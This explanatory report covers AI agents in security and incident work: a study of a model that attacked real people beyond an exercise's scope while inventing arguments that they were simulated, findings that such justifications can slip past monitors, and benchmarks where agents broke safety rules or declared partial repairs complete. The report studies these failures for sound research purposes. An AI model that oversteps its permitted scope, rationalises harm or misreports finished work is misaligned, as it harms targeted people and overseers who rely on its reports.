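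In the incident, the model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. That could have been an honest mistake, since security exercises often include such characters. To check, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of earlier work that the model would have had just before a key action. They inserted up to 16 statements or hints that a person it was targeting was real, was not part of the exercise and was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying all tool results. Separately, they asked the model directly about the person and what the exercise allowed.

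After an average of about four additions of evidence, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

If the model had attacked only because it took the people for simulated characters, the added facts should have stopped it. The explicit prohibition worked in 22 of 25 replays, so the model could respond to what was in its summary, but it responded far more to an order than to facts that should have led it to the same decision. This gives companies a reason to state limits explicitly rather than rely on an agent to infer them. They also need to enforce those limits, because the prohibition failed in the other 3 replays.

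The model's justifications suggest the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument it made that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model often inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although people who use such tools keep the same file. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. The researchers see this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. A model trained on many simulated exercises might also tend to assume out of habit that people are simulated, which would make its errors one-sided too. But habit alone would not explain why the model answered correctly when asked and attacked anyway.

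These results don't show intent in the human sense. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models wrote nothing about such harm, which looks more like neglect than a decision to do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, because it would require detailed information about the training.

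Other models showed a similar mismatch. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

One weakness of the method is that a model may notice the simulation and correctly conclude that nobody is at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, which may partly explain its good record. Another weakness is that the added facts appeared in a summary, whereas a real company would usually state such limits in its instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

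An agent's false justifications also make it harder to find the step at which it went wrong. Anthropic judged that its monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour in one of its earlier incidents because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did. A model that reads a trajectory to find the decisive error can be misled by the same kind of justification and miss the step. This is a reason to use methods such as FALAT, which works out what should have happened before it reads the agent's reasoning, and to check that reasoning against records that the agent did not write.

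## Finding the cause of a production incident

Searching a trajectory for the decisive step works only once someone knows which agent run to search. When a live system fails, the engineer on call usually starts with only a symptom, such as slow pages or a customer's complaint. The cause could be an agent, a colleague or a broken disk.

### From a symptom to a tested cause

Root cause analysis means working back from the symptoms of an incident to what caused them. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of telemetry that help. These are logs; metrics, such as error rates and memory use over time; events, which record actions such as restarts; and traces, which follow a request from one service to the next and show where it slowed down or failed.

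The engineer uses these to work out when the trouble began and which alarms are related, then looks for anything that changed shortly before. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) cites a study in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of the most serious incidents at one large cloud service. But a change that came just before the trouble may not have caused it. To find out, the engineer has to predict something that would be true only if that change were the cause, then check it.

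Wu took several weeks to find out why his assistant's backups had failed for 60 days. The data ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format and a disconnected cable. One repair fixed a real problem with file ownership, but the backups kept failing. After each wrong explanation, he collected a new kind of data instead of guessing at another code change, and he eventually found the cause in the Mac's security log.

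Engineers usually restore service before they find the cause of a failure, because users can't wait for the explanation. They may roll back a release, restart a program or move traffic elsewhere. But a restart can erase evidence, and the fault may return. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym* that a program that only kept restarting things could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by clearing the alarm without fixing the defect.

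### An alarm from the wrong service

Bi and colleagues follow one incident through a test system built like an online shop. The website calls a cart service, and the cart calls an inventory service to check stock. In the incident, the website and the cart start reporting errors, and the cart's error rate rises about nineteenfold.

The cart looks guilty, but it works. The fault is in a routing entry that should direct requests to the running copies of the inventory service and no longer points to any. Because no requests reach inventory, it records no errors and looks healthier than the services that depend on it. A simple agent that wrote its own database queries found this in about 30 queries, which come down to a few steps:

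| What the agent checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Failing calls, by service | The cart is failing |
| Error messages in the logs | 1,291 lines about failed connections from the cart to inventory |
| Inventory's requests per minute | A fall from about 1,450 to none |
| Inventory's own logs and its place in the system | Enough to name inventory as the source |

An engineer could confirm the answer by sending a request directly to a running copy of the inventory service. If it responds, the service works and the routing is at fault.

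Two agents that researchers had built to find the causes of incidents blamed the cart service. One matched the incident to a written procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls from the alarm and examined only the calls each service received, so it couldn't detect a service that had stopped receiving any. A statistical method that looks for rising measurements ranked the inventory service's falling request count second to last out of 373.

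### Code that nobody remembers

Once engineers have found the faulty service, they have to understand its code well enough to change it safely. Suppose an engineer finds a two-second pause before each payment. It could be a mistake, or it could be there because the payment company rejects faster requests. A programmer who wrote the pause might remember the reason for it, but if an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who ever knew.

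*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that developers build at least a partial understanding of their code as they write it, even when it is messy. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes a lack of this understanding as a debt that comes due when a system fails and nobody on hand can do the reasoning needed to repair it.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects what software practitioners say about this in 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles. One source describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation because no one understood the system. Another points out that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues' memories, while whatever an agent worked out in a session disappears when the session ends. An engineer can later ask a model why the code exists, but the model may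 confidently make up a reason.

The practitioners suggest that, before each change merges, teams record what problem it solves, why the author chose this approach and which unusual cases it has to handle. Some would also require at least one person to fully understand each AI-written change before release. These are individual accounts, so they can't establish how common the problem is or whether the remedies work. Tavantzis and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which people steered by AI finished their programming tasks but were significantly worse at explaining them. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that debugging and understanding code have become the main bottleneck, but Undo, which sells root cause analysis tools, commissioned that survey.

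Agents also increase the number of changes that could have caused an incident. Suppose the shop released 32 changes in the hour before an alarm, and one of them caused it. If reversing a change and checking the result takes ten minutes, checking them one at a time could take more than five hours. A binary search, which reverses half of the remaining candidates each time, takes five rounds, or 50 minutes. But this works only if engineers can reverse the changes separately and a single change caused the fault. The faulty change may also not be among the recent ones, as in the Microsoft 365 outage, where it was more than three months old.

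Agents can help search such a list. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how a colleague messaged at 10pm to say that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for part of a program).

### How well agents diagnose and repair

Researchers test how agents handle production incidents by deliberately breaking a copy of a system. SREGym (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems running) has 90 problems, from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent first names the cause and then attempts a repair. SRE-Marathon instead introduces about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. Some arrive as code changes that have passed the service's own tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 repair tasks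 in three business applications and checks whether each repair survives continued traffic and, where relevant, a restart.

| Benchmark | Best overall score | Best at naming the cause | Best at repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 60.7% named and repaired | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon | 41.3 points out of 100 | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena | 64.3% repaired | Not graded | 64.3% |

In SREGym, agents often repaired a fault they had misdiagnosed. Stratus, the agent with the best repair rate, diagnosed the fault correctly in 61.5% of runs and repaired it in 89% of those. It also repaired the fault in 62% of the runs it misdiagnosed, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that agents sometimes applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom without understanding the fault, and sometimes corrected their diagnosis while working on the repair.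 A company that counts only restored services would therefore overestimate how well its agents understand the faults.

The agents also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw, even when it was a harmless disturbance the researchers had added. When a disk began to fail intermittently, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never examined the disk.

In Incident-Arena, agents usually found a correct first step within minutes. In 1,638 of the runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the 672 failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of work was still waiting. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by pushing a correct setting past its permitted limit. The average pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest of five reasoning-effort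 levels to 43.8% at the highest.

ORCA-bench tests diagnosis from recorded telemetry, so its agents can't attempt repairs. Fu and colleagues report that it has 884 incidents and 195 control cases in which nothing is wrong. Without these controls, an agent that always names a cause could look competent. The weakest model gave an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

Fu and colleagues cite a comparison on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

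### Why the scores differ

The gap between repair rates of 78.5% and 2.4% comes partly from how long agents have to make a repair. SRE-Marathon removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and repairs after that don't count. Its agents start work only once every two minutes, and the median successful repair took 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the agent. SREGym allows half an hour, and Incident-Arena allows an hour.

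The number of simultaneous faults probably matters too. One agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full marathon, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways. SRE-Marathon used two cheap models and a budget under $8 a run, while Incident-Arena's best score came from GPT-6 Astra. None of these benchmarks included the newest models, so current agents may do better.

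Bi and colleagues compared types of agent under the same conditions, using 90 incidents from eight public collections. Three simple set-ups, including OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, named the right cause first in 65% to 77% of cases. Five specially built agents did so in 16% to 53% of cases, and statistical methods in 6% to 39%. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to fixed procedures that skip the decisive evidence, as in the inventory case, but they did not test whether removing the fixed steps would help. They also rebuilt three of the five specially built agents from published descriptions, which may have put those agents at a disadvantage.

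SRE-Marathon suggests the opposite. Its best performer used fixed rules to group the alarms and made one model call per turn. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second with 33.5 points, while Codex and Claude Code scored between 8 and 20. Rules that sort alarms quickly probably help more when six faults overlap and each turn lasts under two minutes, whereas an agent with one incident and up to an hour has time to decide how to investigate. A company choosing between the two designs should test them on incidents like its own.

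### Faults that raise no alarm

In most of these tests, the agent is told at the start that something is wrong. In SRE-Marathon, agents have to work that out from a stream of alerts, but 44 alerting rules already do much of the detection for them.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public incidents involving AI systems and found that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of them. People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Monitoring eventually caught all the infrastructure failures in the set. Public incidents aren't a representative sample, but the pattern suggests that benchmarks built around alarms mostly cover failures that companies already notice.

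Silent faults call for a different kind of search because the change that caused them may not be recent. Suppose a customer reports the shop's gift-card overcharge 60 days after it began, and the shop releases 40 changes a day. Any of 2,400 changes could be the cause. If the shop has kept the details of each price, a binary search through old gift-card orders takes about six checks to find the day the wrong prices began, and narrows the search to that day's 40 changes.

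Wu divides the cause of a silent failure into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the damage and a concealer that hides it. In the shop, the trigger was the careless edit to the voucher rule. The amplifier was the code that vouchers and gift cards shared, and the concealer was telemetry that counted payments without checking prices. Reversing the edit removes only the trigger. In Wu's records, every failure that recurred did so after a repair that had removed only the trigger.

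### Whether agents should respond first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer every alarm and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. He says companies set their alarms to go off rarely because each one may wake an engineer, so they ignore weak signals, such as a slight rise in response times, until these turn into outages. Agents could investigate thousands of small anomalies, write a fix and open a pull request with the evidence attached for an engineer to approve or reject. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it.

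A day later, Hochstein (2026) replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will probably resolve many incidents, but that he worries about the one they can't. Agents need permission to act if they are to repair anything unaided, and a failed repair may make matters worse before a person gets involved. Engineers then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still acting. Automation has to be complex to handle many situations, which makes it harder for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein expects more capable agents to be even harder to predict, because they can pursue a goal in ways that no human colleague would.

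Much of the dispute depends on whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability, and the benchmark results support Hochstein. On the Incident-Arena tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs and declared the job complete in 549 of them. In SRE-Marathon, four agents using the model Kimi K2.5 left users with roughly a quarter to a half more failed or slow requests than if nobody had done anything. The same four agents reduced the harm when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. But none of these benchmarks gives credit for calling a person, so they don't test Tane's whole proposal.

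Tane also suggests a trial that avoids most of the danger Hochstein describes. A company gives an agent read-only access, has it investigate the noisiest alarm for two weeks and compares its conclusions with the engineers'. If the company later lets agents make repairs, engineers will need a way to suspend every agent's permissions at once, so that the agents can't interfere with their work during an outage.

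### People who step in only rarely

Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who only watch an automatic system lose the skills they need to take over from it, because manual skill and knowledge both fade without use. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. These operators also lack a feel for the system's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

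Suppose ten engineers at the shop each handle ten incidents a year. If agents resolve 95 of those 100 incidents, each engineer will handle only one every two years, and it will be one the agents could not resolve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. The engineers who now judge agents' repairs mostly learned by making such repairs themselves.

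Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. The shop's engineers could handle some ordinary incidents without agents and practise on a deliberately broken test copy of the system. This would use some of the time agents were supposed to save. *The Ironies of AI²* (Reed, 2026) discusses the same ironies in the use of AI for incident response. Bainbridge's evidence came from the control of physical processes and from experiments on attention, so it is uncertain how quickly software engineers lose the ability to diagnose faults.

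### What an incident report should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors come from how the agent understood the situation and acted. One incident can involve all three, and one can lead to another. For example, if a program cuts off long error messages (a system factor), the agent may misunderstand a bug (a cognitive error).

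To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's logs as well as documentation of the system and its tools. Public incident databases rarely contain such records, because reporting is voluntary and the records may be sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies make them available to investigators on request. Wu adds that a report has to record how long the failure was silent and who finally noticed it. For the gift-card fault, a report might contain the following entries, with invented details:

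| Entry | Gift-card fault |
|---|---|
| Start, discovery and length of silence | 3 March, 2 May, 60 days |
| Who noticed, and how | A customer compared a receipt with the price on the website |
| Why no alarm went off | Telemetry counted payments but didn't check prices |
| Origin of the change | The agent's model version, finance's exact request and the agent's stated reasons |
| Tools and approval | The agent could edit pricing code, and an automatic reviewer approved the change |
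| Service restored | Rollback, 40 minutes after the complaint |
| Cause confirmed, and by what test | The next day, by pricing old orders with both versions of the code |
| Agents' actions during the response | One agent restarted the checkout, with no effect |
| Damage still to repair | 3,000 orders to refund |

If the shop measured the incident only from the complaint to the rollback, it would record a 40-minute problem, even though it had overcharged customers for two months. Wu suggests tracking how long failures go unnoticed as a separate measure of reliability, because in his experience silent failures take 10 to 100 times as long to notice as to repair.
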